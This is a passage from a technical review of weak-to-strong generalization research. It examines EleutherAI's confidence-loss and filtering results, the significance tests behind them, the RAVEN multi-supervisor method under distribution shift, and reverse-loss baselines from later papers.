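- **Filtering.** The researchers drop the 10% of examples on which the probe disagrees most with the weak labels, and the student trains on the rest.

The researchers also tried filtering with TopoFilter, an existing method for removing mislabelled data. It links examples that have similar activations and the same label, and keeps the largest connected group for each label. It then removes examples whose neighbours mostly have other labels. The researchers adjusted this last step so that TopoFilter would also remove 10% of the data. On seven datasets the grouping step alone removed more than that, so the amount of data also differs in those comparisons.

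All three uses did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training. The probe experiments occasionally beat the normal student on a dataset but did poorly on many others, with some PGR values so low that the researchers cut them off the chart. The filtering failure is the most interesting because AI agents at Anthropic later arrived at a similar method.

The gain from filtering depends on how many of the discarded labels are wrong. Suppose 10,000 weak labels are 80% accurate and a filter discards 1,000 of them. If all the discarded labels were wrong, accuracy would rise to 88.9%. If only half were wrong, it would rise to 83.3%. A probe that disagrees with the supervisor mainly on difficult questions would do worse still, because it would discard correct labels from the examples the student learns most from. OpenAI's experiments had already suggested that removing hard examples lowers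 accuracy.

Badly chosen settings probably do not explain the failure. The researchers varied the number of neighbours, the penalty and the layer, and compared each probe's AUC with that of the weak labels. They found no combination obviously better than the one they had used, even though they judged the probes against true labels, which a real supervisor would not have. With more than 50 neighbours, the nearest-neighbour probe slowly improved on some datasets but steadily got worse on most. Logistic regression did best near the penalty they had chosen, "when it works at all". Middle layers seemed slightly better than early or late ones. The search covered only the probes' own predictions, so a different filtering fraction might have changed the filtering results.

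### How strong is 16 out of 21?

The confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI ran two significance tests on the differences and concluded that the evidence for a positive effect was weak. A third test, which isn't in EleutherAI's post, uses only the count of 16 out of 21 and gives a much more favourable result.

| Test | What it uses | One-sided p-value |
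|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The average difference, relative to how much the differences vary | .135 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The direction of each difference and its rank by size | .079 |
| Sign test | Only the number of datasets with a gain | .013 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the confidence loss made no difference. For the sign test, no difference means each dataset is as likely to show a gain as a loss, like 21 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 2,097,152 possible sequences of tosses, 27,896 have 16 or more heads, which is 1.3%.

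The tests can give different results because a method can help on most datasets and still gain little on average. Suppose the confidence loss added 1 point on each of 16 datasets and subtracted 3.2 points on each of the other five. The average effect would be zero, but the sign test would still give a p-value of .013. If the five losses were 2 points each, the average would be a gain of 0.29 points and the t-test would give a p-value of about .16, close to the one EleutherAI found.

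The Wilcoxon result suggests that something like this happened. The test ranks the 21 differences from smallest to largest, ignoring direction, and adds up the ranks of the gains and the losses separately. A p-value of .079 corresponds to a total of roughly 75 for the losses. If none of the other five datasets was an exact tie, their average rank was about 15, compared with 11 for all 21 datasets, so the five losses tended to be larger than the gains.

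The sign test is more relevant to whether the confidence loss is likelier to help than to harm on a new dataset, and the t-test to how much it would gain on average over many datasets. For someone worried about a model that occasionally generalises very badly, the size of the rare drops in performance, which the sign test does not measure, matters more than the number of improvements.

The p-value of .013 also deserves little weight because a researcher who picks the most favourable of several tests after seeing the results will find "significant" effects too often. A crude correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives .040 for three tests. The team also compared three modified losses with cross-entropy, and correcting for nine comparisons would give .12. This correction is too harsh because the tests use the same data and tend to agree, but it shows that the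 result may be much weaker than it first appears.

The sign test also assumes that the datasets are independent, but many are similar, and the two versions of SciQ contain the same questions. If both versions were among the 16 wins, counting them once would leave 15 wins out of 20 and a p-value of .021. Other datasets overlap less obviously, for example by all testing reading comprehension, and every result comes from the same two pretrained models. The effective number of independent tests is therefore below 21 by an unknown amount.

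The post describes no repeat runs with different seeds, and small gains could easily reverse by chance in a second run. If one of the 16 wins became a loss, the p-value would rise to .039, and if two did, it would be .095. The post also doesn't specify whether the t-test and Wilcoxon test compare AUC or PGR. If they compare PGR, a few datasets with narrow gaps could account for much of the variation.

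The study was too small to reliably detect a modest average effect, so its results don't show that the confidence loss is useless. A p-value of .135 with 21 datasets means that the average gain was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the gains across datasets. If the true effect were that large, a study of this size would reach the usual .05 threshold only about 30% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require around 100 datasets, far more than any weak-to-strong study covered so far.

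Two of the post's authors soon used the confidence loss again with the same pair of models. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a labelling budget between cheap weak labels and expensive true ones. They trained students on weak labels first and then on true labels, with or without the confidence loss in the weak stage. Averaged over three datasets and three seeds, with a true label costing ten times as much as a weak one, the version with the confidence loss was never ahead:

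| Budget, in true labels | Accuracy without confidence loss | Accuracy with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% ± 3 | 59% ± 2 |
| 65 | 70% ± 2 | 69% ± 3 |
| 257 | 77% ± 2 | 76% ± 3 |
| 1,025 | 82% ± 2 | 82% ± 2 |
| 4,097 | 87% ± 1 | 86% ± 1 |

At the largest budget, the best choice was to buy only true labels, which skips the weak stage. The two columns therefore describe the same procedure, and the one-point difference between them must be noise. The one-point differences at smaller budgets are no better evidence of a real effect. The two smallest budgets bought only weak labels, so they test the confidence loss directly, but with very little data (at most 170 and 650 labels). Mallen and Belrose concluded that the loss is "not particularly effective". With only three datasets, their result can't rule out the small benefit that 16 wins out of 21 might suggest, but it doesn't support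 it either.

### Two explanations for the weak results

EleutherAI offers two explanations for why so little worked. One is that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly all of Llama's knowledge about these tasks, in which case no change to the training could add much.

This explanation has to account for the remaining gap between the student and the ceiling. It could still be right if true labels teach the ceiling model something new, such as a dataset's conventions, so that the ceiling overstates what the model knew beforehand. Results from other models make this less plausible. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, students correctly answered only 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. Mallen and Belrose also argue that finetuning on these tasks mostly brings out existing knowledge, because training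 on a few dozen or a few hundred examples often improves answers to unrelated questions. If they are right, much of the remaining gap is knowledge that weak labels failed to bring out, and better methods could still improve on naive finetuning.

The other explanation is that the models were too small for the confidence loss to matter. In OpenAI's experiments, the confidence loss worked best with a very large student, and the post shows where its own pair would fall on OpenAI's chart. OpenAI expresses model size as pretraining compute relative to GPT-4, which the researchers had to estimate from the number of parameters. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training text, so it grows with the square of the parameter count if developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters.

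The researchers assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters. The student, Llama 3 8B, is then 250 times smaller than GPT-4 and would have about 62,500 times less compute. The supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, is 4,000 times smaller than GPT-4 and would have 16 million times less compute. OpenAI's range spans seven orders of magnitude, so the supervisor is near the bottom and the student is nearly five orders of magnitude below the top. In that part of the chart, the lines for the confidence loss and naive finetuning are close together.

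EleutherAI found little effect, as OpenAI's own curves predict for a pair of this size, so this is not a failed replication of OpenAI's large gain. The result still limits how widely the original claim applies, because most outside researchers work with models of about this size and can't expect the improvement OpenAI saw with GPT-4.

The estimate of Llama's position is rough because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text than is usual for a model of its size. Its real pretraining compute is therefore much closer to GPT-4's than the square rule implies. If the benefit of the confidence loss depends on compute, Llama should have benefited more than the post's calculation suggests. The size of the gap between student and supervisor, or the student's accuracy on the task, may matter more, but testing a single pair of models can't show which factor is responsible.

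### The need for a trustworthy validation signal

Results varied strongly between datasets. The researchers conclude that if a method helps on some tasks and harms on others, its users need a way to tell which kind they have. The researchers could check this in the experiment by comparing the student with the true answers, but users of a superhuman model would have only unreliable human judgements.

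Weak labels can't fill this role, for the same reason that they are a poor guide to early stopping. Suppose a supervisor is 75% accurate, one student copies it exactly, and another student is 85% accurate. Measured against the supervisor's labels, the copy scores 100% and the better student scores at most 90%, because it must disagree with the supervisor on at least 10% of the questions.

It might help to predict where weak-to-strong training will work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that students gained more accuracy from training when their errors overlapped less with their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so most of the apparent predictive power came from that difference. Calculating their measure of similarity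 also requires true labels, because it corrects for how often each model is right.

EleutherAI therefore argues that weak-to-strong training is not a complete solution to supervising superhuman models. Even if a student happens to generalise as its developers hoped, they need to verify this with something more reliable than ordinary human supervision. The post doesn't specify what they could use. One candidate is a small set of questions that experts have checked at great expense, though the number of questions developers would need depends on what they want to detect.

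If two students differ by 10 points in accuracy and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions, about 80 checked questions would make that difference twice its standard error. If they differ by 1 point and exactly one is right on 10% of the questions, it would take about 4,000. A small trusted set could therefore catch a student that had generalised badly, but choosing between methods a point apart would require a much larger set. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, with 4,000 true labels, the best strategy was already to train on them directly and buy no weak labels.

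## Seven methods compared when the data shifts

In EleutherAI's experiment, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. People supervising an advanced model may have to label unfamiliar data. A radiologist used to one type of scanner, for example, may misread images from another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Myeongho Jeon, Jan Sobotka, Suhwan Choi and Maria Brbić trained supervisors on one distribution of data and had them label data from another. They compared naive finetuning with six existing methods and their own, RAVEN.

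The student and the ceiling model are both trained and tested on the new data, but the ceiling model trains on true labels. The gap between supervisor and ceiling therefore includes both the difference in ability between the two models and whatever the supervisor never learned about the new data.

### Students that fall behind their supervisors

Averaged over two experiments, students did worse than their supervisors on 11 of the 19 kinds of image damage in ImageNet-C. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet in its published form, and the student did worse on 6 kinds. In the other, the researchers retrained AlexNet's last layer with five different seeds, and the student did worse on 14. For five of the 11 kinds, the student did worse in only one experiment, so the exact count means little.

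The drop in PGR is much more robust. With the published AlexNet, PGR was 74% on undamaged photographs and below 10% on 16 of the 19 kinds of damage. The gaps on damaged photographs were all wider than 12 points, so small denominators can't explain the drop. Some supervisors provided very few correct labels. For example, AlexNet correctly classified only 4% of photographs with impulse noise, while the ceiling was 37%.

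An independent group found a similar weakness with a different kind of shift. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* reports experiments on four image datasets where a misleading cue, such as a bird's background, usually matches the right answer. The student's gain over its supervisor shrank as the share of examples that break this pattern became more different between the student's data and the supervisor's. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, the gain shrank even if the student's data was better balanced.

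### The six existing methods

Jeon and colleagues used OpenAI's code for the confidence loss. For bootstrapping between the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, they used an intermediate model with 3 billion.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, changed the confidence loss so that the weight on the student's own answer varies from example to example. They wanted the student to rely on itself when it is confident and on the supervisor otherwise. Their formula for the weight simplifies to

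β = p_w / (p_s + p_w)

where p_s is the probability the student gives its own preferred answer and p_w is the probability it gives the supervisor's. If the two agree, β is 0.5. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor's answer is "no", β is only 0.2. The printed formula therefore gives the student's answer the least weight where it disagrees most confidently, which seems to be the opposite of the intention. Jeon and colleagues ran the original code, which may differ from the formula.

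The other three methods use several supervisors. The uniform ensemble simply averages the predictions of three supervisors trained with different random seeds.

In the Bayesian method, from *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, the student learns an amount of evidence for each answer instead of a single probability. Evidence of 9 for "yes" and 1 for "no" gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Evidence of 90 and 10 gives the same probability with more certainty. This lets the student represent how much further supervisors' opinions might vary.

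Co-supervised learning replaces one general supervisor with specialists. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) first trained the student on a generalist's labels. For each example, they then took the label from the specialist that agreed best with the student, dropped labels that were too unlikely under the student's predictions, and trained again. Each further round used narrower specialists. The method raised PGR by more than 15% on ImageNet, but they tested it only on images and wrote that its value for language was unclear.

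### How RAVEN weights its supervisors

RAVEN also trains the student on a weighted average of several supervisors' predictions, but the weights change during training. With three supervisors, the loss for image classification is

L = CE(*f*, θ₁*w*₁ + θ₂*w*₂ + θ₃*w*₃)

where *f* is the student's prediction, the *w*s are the supervisors' predictions and the weights θ add up to 1. Training alternates between improving the student with the weights fixed and lowering the same loss by changing only the weights. Because the loss equals the weighted average of the student's cross-entropies against each supervisor, the second step moves weight towards the supervisors that the student already agrees with.

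Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and three equally weighted supervisors give it 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The combined label is 0.6, and the student's cross-entropies against the three supervisors are 0.36, 0.64 and 1.33. Subtracting a tenth of each cross-entropy from the corresponding weight, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1, gives 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. This raises the combined label to 0.65. In actual training, the steps are much smaller and average over many examples.

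This step measures agreement rather than accuracy, so an untrained student could favor whichever supervisor happened to resemble it. RAVEN therefore starts with a warm-up that weights the supervisors equally and trains the student only on examples where they all give the same answer.

In the image experiments, RAVEN usually gave the most accurate supervisor the highest weight. The paper's explanation assumes that the supervisors' average prediction resembles that of the best one. If most supervisors made the same mistake, the weights would presumably favour the majority. On two of the three datasets, RAVEN sometimes failed to pick out the best supervisor. The supervisors differed more in accuracy in those runs than in the successful ones, so the choice of supervisor mattered more.

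### Results on images

The three shifted datasets contain photos of animals from cameras in new locations (iWildCam), tissue samples from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from new time periods (FMoW). As in OpenAI's image experiment, AlexNet was the supervisor, and the researchers trained only a probe on top of a fixed model, in this case DINO. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs, with PGR in brackets, both in percent.

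| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | ImageNet, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 43.8 | 66.9 | 26.2 | 54.9 |
| Naive finetuning | 46.8 (4.2) | 67.8 (2.5) | 25.7 (−1.3) | 66.8 (61.0) |
| Confidence loss | 48.0 (6.5) | 68.9 (5.9) | 24.8 (−4.0) | 68.3 (68.1) |
| Bootstrapping | 48.8 (8.1) | 70.8 (12.2) | 26.0 (−0.4) | 65.7 (55.4) |
| Vision superalignment | 47.9 (6.4) | 67.9 (2.5) | 25.6 (−1.6) | 67.9 (65.9) |
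| Uniform ensemble, 3 supervisors | 49.4 (9.7) | 72.2 (17.1) | 27.5 (4.3) | 67.1 (62.0) |
| Bayesian, 3 supervisors | 50.0 (10.9) | 68.7 (5.1) | 25.9 (−0.7) | 50.0 (−24.0) |
| Co-supervised, 5 or 7 supervisors | 49.8 (10.0) | 70.0 (14.1) | 28.7 (13.2) | 68.6 (69.5) |
| RAVEN, 3 supervisors | 52.8 (16.3) | 73.7 (21.5) | 29.5 (10.1) | 67.9 (66.3) |
| RAVEN, 5 or 7 supervisors | 55.5 (22.1) | 73.5 (21.5) | 31.9 (14.1) | 68.4 (68.6) |
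| Strong ceiling | 94.8 | 97.9 | 59.7 | 74.5 |

On the shifted datasets, the standard deviation between runs was mostly 1.5 to 4 points, so one-point differences deserve little weight. Each run used three supervisors from a shared pool, and neighbouring runs had two of the three in common, so the results would probably vary more if each run had fresh supervisors.

Bootstrapping beat naive finetuning by 1.9 points on iWildCam and 3.0 on Camelyon17 but trailed it by 1.1 on ImageNet, where results varied by only about 0.1 between runs. The confidence loss beat naive finetuning by a clear 1.4 points on ImageNet but had no reliable effect on the shifted data.

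RAVEN had the highest accuracy on all three shifted datasets, though even its best students remained far below the ceiling. Much of its gain over naive finetuning came from having several supervisors. Across the three datasets, naive finetuning averaged 46.8% accuracy, the uniform ensemble 49.8%, the ensemble with the warm-up 50.5% and full RAVEN 52.0%. Without a shift, RAVEN had no clear advantage. With seven supervisors on ImageNet, it was 0.25 points behind co-supervised learning and only 0.1 points ahead of the confidence loss, which needs just one supervisor.

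The Bayesian method's result on ImageNet is suspicious because its student did worse than the supervisor even without a shift. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and used supervisors that differed only in random seed, whereas the original experiment used supervisors from three model families. With the confidence loss, the Bayesian method had a PGR of 0.756 on science questions, against 0.661 for a plain ensemble. Without that loss, the figures were 0.600 and 0.586, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

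Further image experiments suggest that the Bayesian method does better when its supervisors are more varied. With supervisors that differed only in seed, it averaged 1.5 points below the uniform ensemble on the shifted datasets. It was 0.8 points ahead when the supervisors had different architectures and 0.7 ahead when they had learned from different data. The poor main results are therefore only weak evidence against the method as its authors designed it.

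### Results on Amazon reviews

In the main text experiment, the supervisors learned to predict star ratings from some people's reviews and then labelled other people's reviews. The next table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs, for a Llama pair of 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen pair of 0.5 and 7 billion.

| Method | Llama 1B to 8B | PGR (%) | Qwen 0.5B to 7B | PGR (%) |
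|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 68.17 ± 0.02 | | 66.34 ± 0.06 | |
| Naive finetuning | 68.60 ± 0.10 | 10.9 | 67.69 ± 0.15 | 30.4 |
| Confidence loss | 68.19 ± 0.18 | 0.5 | 67.12 ± 0.21 | 17.6 |
| Bootstrapping | 68.59 ± 0.06 | 10.6 | 67.79 ± 0.04 | 32.6 |
| Vision superalignment | 67.88 ± 0.15 | −7.4 | 67.26 ± 0.06 | 20.7 |
| Uniform ensemble | 68.45 ± 0.24 | 7.0 | 67.64 ± 0.06 | 29.2 |
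| Bayesian | 67.03 ± 0.69 | −28.7 | 64.44 ± 0.12 | −43.0 |
| Co-supervised | 69.95 ± 0.14 | 44.8 | 67.60 ± 0.13 | 28.3 |
| RAVEN | 71.14 ± 0.11 | 74.6 | 70.15 ± 0.09 | 85.9 |
| Strong ceiling | 72.15 ± 0.02 | | 70.78 ± 0.03 | |

Co-supervised learning is clearly the best of the six existing methods on the Llama pair but slightly worse than naive finetuning on the Qwen pair. The gaps between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling are only 4.0 and 4.4 points, so accuracy is easier to judge than PGR. Co-supervised learning beats naive finetuning by 1.35 points with Llama, about ten times the standard deviation between runs, and trails it by 0.09 points with Qwen, less than the standard deviation.

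The evidence therefore supports a real gain on one pair and no detectable gain or harm on the other. This difference is still a serious problem for anyone choosing a method, because a researcher who had tested only the Llama pair would have reported that co-supervised learning quadruples PGR. The two pairs differ in model family, size ratio and supervisor accuracy, so the experiment can't show which of these matters.

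The researchers also tested a larger Qwen student on the shifted reviews. They tested both original pairs on reviews by people whose other reviews the supervisor was trained on. The format is the same as in the image table.

| Method | Qwen 0.5B to 14B, new reviewers | Llama 1B to 8B, familiar reviewers | Qwen 0.5B to 7B, familiar reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 66.34 | 69.74 | 67.71 |
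| Naive finetuning | 70.97 (49.7) | 70.23 (31.0) | 68.61 (52.6) |
| Confidence loss | 70.82 (48.0) | 70.02 (17.3) | 68.18 (27.4) |
| Bootstrapping | 70.00 (39.2) | 70.06 (20.0) | 68.32 (36.0) |
| Vision superalignment | 70.20 (41.3) | 70.02 (17.7) | 68.10 (23.1) |
| Uniform ensemble | 70.52 (44.8) | 70.33 (37.3) | 68.50 (46.1) |
| Bayesian | 59.07 (−78.0) | 66.29 (−217.9) | 63.23 (−262.8) |
| Co-supervised | 70.98 (49.8) | 69.97 (14.3) | 68.56 (50.1) |
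| RAVEN | 71.34 (53.6) | 70.44 (44.0) | 68.94 (72.0) |
| Strong ceiling | 75.66 | 71.33 | 69.42 |

Co-supervised learning did not help in any of these three settings. With the Llama pair on familiar reviewers, it scored 0.26 points below naive finetuning, so its advantage seems to depend on the data shift as well as the models.

The confidence loss trailed naive finetuning by 0.15 to 0.57 points in all five comparisons on Amazon reviews, in line with OpenAI's results for smaller students. It may also have trailed because its half-and-half threshold has no direct equivalent with five star ratings. Bootstrapping matched naive finetuning in two comparisons and trailed it in the other three.

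The vision-superalignment loss did not keep its advantage over the confidence loss. Guo and colleagues had found it 0.2 to 0.4 points better on five pairs of image classifiers trained only on the supervisor's predictions. Jeon and colleagues compared the two losses in 11 image and text classification settings, and the vision-superalignment loss was better in two, tied in one and worse in eight, mostly by small margins.

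In two of those settings, the supervisor was trained on Indian medical exam questions and labelled American ones. Its accuracy was 25.7%, about the same as guessing among four options, so we can learn little about any of the methods from these results.

### How far to trust RAVEN's lead

On the two main text pairs, RAVEN beat naive finetuning by about 2.5 points, far more than the variation between runs. It also led in three experiments on preferences between chatbot replies, judged by GPT-4o. On harmlessness, for example, GPT-4o compared each student's replies with those of the same model before training, and preferred the student's replies 64.0% of the time for RAVEN and 61.4% for naive finetuning. The only other methods tested there were the uniform ensemble and the Bayesian method, because the rest did not fit the task.

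RAVEN's lead shrinks in other setups. With the same 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen supervisors, it fell from 2.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter student to 0.4 for the 14-billion-parameter one. On familiar reviewers, it was 0.2 to 0.3 points. In a separate comparison with GPT-2 supervising the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, RAVEN's average PGR was 29.8%, compared with 29.5% for naive finetuning.

It's also unclear why RAVEN works so well on the two main text pairs. The authors attribute its success largely to finding the most accurate supervisor. But the text supervisors were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.06 points, so none was much better than the others. Training on one supervisor gave the Llama student 68.60%, and averaging three gave 68.45%. Any fixed weights between one supervisor and an equal average should give a similar result, yet RAVEN reached 71.14%.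 The warm-up on unanimous examples may be responsible, but the tests that removed one component at a time covered only images.

Jeon and colleagues compared RAVEN, their own method, with its rivals, which can unintentionally bias the results in its favour. They searched for good settings for every method, but RAVEN has two extra settings, the length of the warm-up and how fast the weights change. Its search grid for images had 192 combinations. They also adapted co-supervised learning to new datasets by training specialists on groups of cameras, hospitals or reviewers. A different grouping might have produced better specialists.

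All of these results for RAVEN come from its own authors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* cites the RAVEN paper but doesn't re-test the method in its main experiments. It proposes a different remedy, retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about, and compares this only with naive finetuning. An outside re-test of RAVEN would be most informative if it used the Amazon reviews and new supervisors, and tested the warm-up and the adaptive weights separately.

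## Old methods re-run as baselines in newer papers

Many re-tests of weak-to-strong methods appear in papers that propose a new method, such as Jeon and colleagues' paper on RAVEN. The older methods serve as baselines and get little discussion, but the results cover models and tasks that EleutherAI and OpenAI did not try.

### Reverse losses

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, proposed swapping the student and the supervisor in the loss. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of *w* and the student gives it *f*, the two versions of cross-entropy are:

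Ordinary: −[*w* log *f* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *f*)]

Reverse: −[*f* log *w* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *w*)]

Reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student is certain of whichever answer the supervisor prefers. Reverse KL divergence subtracts the student's entropy from reverse cross-entropy, so it is lowest when the student's probabilities *f* equal the supervisor's probabilities *w*.

The losses differ most when the student confidently rejects a label. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.05. The gradient on the student's log-odds, which determines how hard training pushes the student towards "yes", is 0.75 under ordinary cross-entropy, 0.21 under reverse KL and 0.07 under reverse cross-entropy. For an undecided student at 0.5, the three values are similar (0.30, 0.35 and 0.35). Reverse losses therefore have little effect on a confident student, whether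 it is right or wrong. The confidence loss is meant to do something similar but needs a threshold and an extra weight.

Yao and colleagues tested reverse losses on two sets of paired chatbot replies. The student had to pick the more harmless reply in CAI-Harmless and the more helpful one in HH-RLHF. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat the ordinary loss in all 12 comparisons. With Pythia models, reverse losses won only 7 of 12. If each comparison were a coin flip, 7 or more wins would occur 39% of the time. They suggest that Pythia supervisors make less noisy labels, so reverse losses would have less noise to correct.

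They also proved that a student trained with reverse KL must beat its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree. The proof assumes that training changes only the last layer, that some setting of this layer gives exactly the right answers, and that the possible students form a convex set. A later paper with three of the same authors acknowledges that classifiers typically violate the convexity assumption, so the theorem motivates the method more than it guarantees the improvement.

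### Results from four papers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes mixing ordinary and reverse cross-entropy. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proposes using the student's own labels for questions it can probably answer correctly, and compares this method with five older losses. One is the Jensen–Shannon loss, which treats student and supervisor symmetrically by comparing each with the average of the two. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained students on eight tasks at once and tried strong-to-strong training before proposing a way to select labels.

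The table compares the older methods with naive finetuning. Ranges and means are accuracy differences, in percentage points, across all the dataset and model combinations in each row.

| Method | Tested by | Datasets | Model pairs | Runs | Difference from naive finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Yao and colleagues | CAI-Harmless, HH-RLHF | 6 GPT-2 pairs | 3 | Better in 12 of 12 |
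| Reverse losses | Yao and colleagues | CAI-Harmless, HH-RLHF | 6 Pythia pairs | 3 | Better in 7 of 12 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.2 | Yao and colleagues | CAI-Harmless | GPT-2 pairs | 3 | Slightly better |
| Confidence loss | Xu and colleagues | CAI-Harmless | 3 GPT-2 and 3 Qwen pairs | At least 3 | −0.4 to +0.6, mean −0.1 |
| Confidence loss | Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 3 GPT-2 and 3 Qwen pairs | At least 3 | 0.0 to +1.7, mean +0.6 |
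| Confidence loss | Xu and colleagues | Amazon Polarity (product reviews) | 3 Qwen pairs | At least 3 | +0.3 to +0.6, mean +0.5 |
| Confidence loss | Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | AlexNet and 2 DINO students | At least 3 | 0.0 and +1.4 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | Xu and colleagues | CAI-Harmless | 3 GPT-2 and 3 Qwen pairs | At least 3 | −1.1 to +0.7, mean −0.3 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 3 GPT-2 and 3 Qwen pairs | At least 3 | +0.2 to +1.4, mean +0.7 |
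| Reverse cross-entropy | Xu and colleagues | Amazon Polarity | 3 Qwen pairs | At least 3 | 0.0 to +0.8, mean +0.4 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | AlexNet and 2 DINO students | At least 3 | −17.0 and −12.1 |
| Confidence loss | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA | GPT-2 and Qwen 1.8B, each with Qwen 14B | Not reported | −3.7 to +4.3, mean +0.8 |
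| Product loss | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA | As above | Not reported | −4.9 to +3.7, mean +0.8 |
| Vision-superalignment loss | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA | As above | Not reported | −4.2 to +1.5, mean −1.7 |
| Reverse KL | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA | As above | Not reported | +0.4 to +2.1, mean +1.1 |
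| Jensen–Shannon loss | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA | As above | Not reported | −0.1 to +2.5, mean +0.9 |
| Strong-to-strong training | Zhou and colleagues | 8 tasks together | 3 Qwen1.5 pairs | Not given in the main text | Worse |

### The confidence loss on preference data

OpenAI found that the confidence loss did not work on its ChatGPT preference data. On HH-RLHF, which also records preferences between chatbot replies, Xu and colleagues found that it beat naive finetuning for all six model pairs, though by less than 0.2 points for the three GPT-2 pairs. On CAI-Harmless, it did worse than naive finetuning for five of the same six pairs. When Qwen 1.8B supervised Qwen 14B, the confidence loss gained 1.7 points on HH-RLHF but lost 0.4 on CAI-Harmless, so the size gap between the models can't explain the difference.

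Students were about 95% accurate on CAI-Harmless and 68% on HH-RLHF, so CAI-Harmless was easier and left much less room for improvement. That could explain a smaller benefit on CAI-Harmless, but not a loss.

The comparison also favored the confidence loss, because Xu and colleagues ran it with six combinations of settings and reported the best, while naive finetuning had no such settings to vary. If the six combinations were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best would score about 1.3 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. This makes the small gains on HH-RLHF and Amazon Polarity less convincing. The result on CAI-Harmless is stronger evidence against the confidence loss, because the method mostly lost there despite this advantage.

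Xu and colleagues may also have run a different method from OpenAI's. In OpenAI's version, the weight on the student's own answers starts at zero and rises. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the rising weight is on the supervisor's labels, so the student would begin by training entirely on its own guesses. This may be only a notation error, but if the code matches the formula, their results provide little evidence about OpenAI's method.

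Yao and colleagues had earlier reported a slight gain from the confidence loss on CAI-Harmless with GPT-2 models, but they fixed α, the weight on the student's own answers, at 0.2, while OpenAI had raised it to 0.5 or 0.75. Yao's group chose the lower value because they worried that the loss would be unstable with batches of only 16 examples. At α = 0.2, the student's answer can outweigh a contrary label only if the supervisor is less than 62.5% confident in that label, whereas at 0.5 it almost always does. Their result therefore supports a much milder version of the method.

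### Reverse cross-entropy on more data

Reverse cross-entropy also had mixed results when its proponents tested it more widely. It lost by 0.5 to 1.1 points on CAI-Harmless for all three Qwen pairs, and by 12 and 17 points on ImageNet.

The number of possible answers may explain the failure on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. An untrained student gives each class a probability of about 0.001, and the gradient of reverse cross-entropy is proportional to that probability. If the supervisor gives its preferred class 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly, the push towards that class is about 70 times weaker than under ordinary cross-entropy. On a yes/no task, an undecided student gives each answer 0.5, so the gradient doesn't shrink in this way. The earlier successes all came from two-way choices, where this problem doesn't arise.

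Xu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for reverse cross-entropy when they made every label less certain by moving it towards 0.5, in the most extreme case turning 0.9 into 0.5004. Reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while ordinary cross-entropy deteriorated quickly. But moving the labels this way doesn't change which answer they favour, and rounding them to 0 or 1 would undo it. The experiment therefore shows that reverse cross-entropy can handle underconfident labels, but doesn't test whether it can handle wrong ones.

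Their proposed mixture uses reverse cross-entropy only for the least confident 5% to 30% of labels. It beat naive finetuning in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. They again reported the best of several settings, this time four. The average gain was 0.3 points on CAI-Harmless and 1.0 on HH-RLHF. If scores for the same method varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, choosing the best of four would be enough to produce the gain on CAI-Harmless.

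### Five older losses side by side

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is useful for comparing the five older losses because its researchers wanted their own method to beat all of them, so they had little reason to favour one over another.

Reverse KL was the only one of the five that never did worse than naive finetuning. It won all six comparisons, which would happen by chance once in 64 times if they were independent, but comparisons that share three datasets and one student model aren't fully independent. Counting its 12 wins on GPT-2 as well, reverse KL has the best record of the older losses in these papers. The researchers did not test reverse cross-entropy, so this evidence doesn't cover it.

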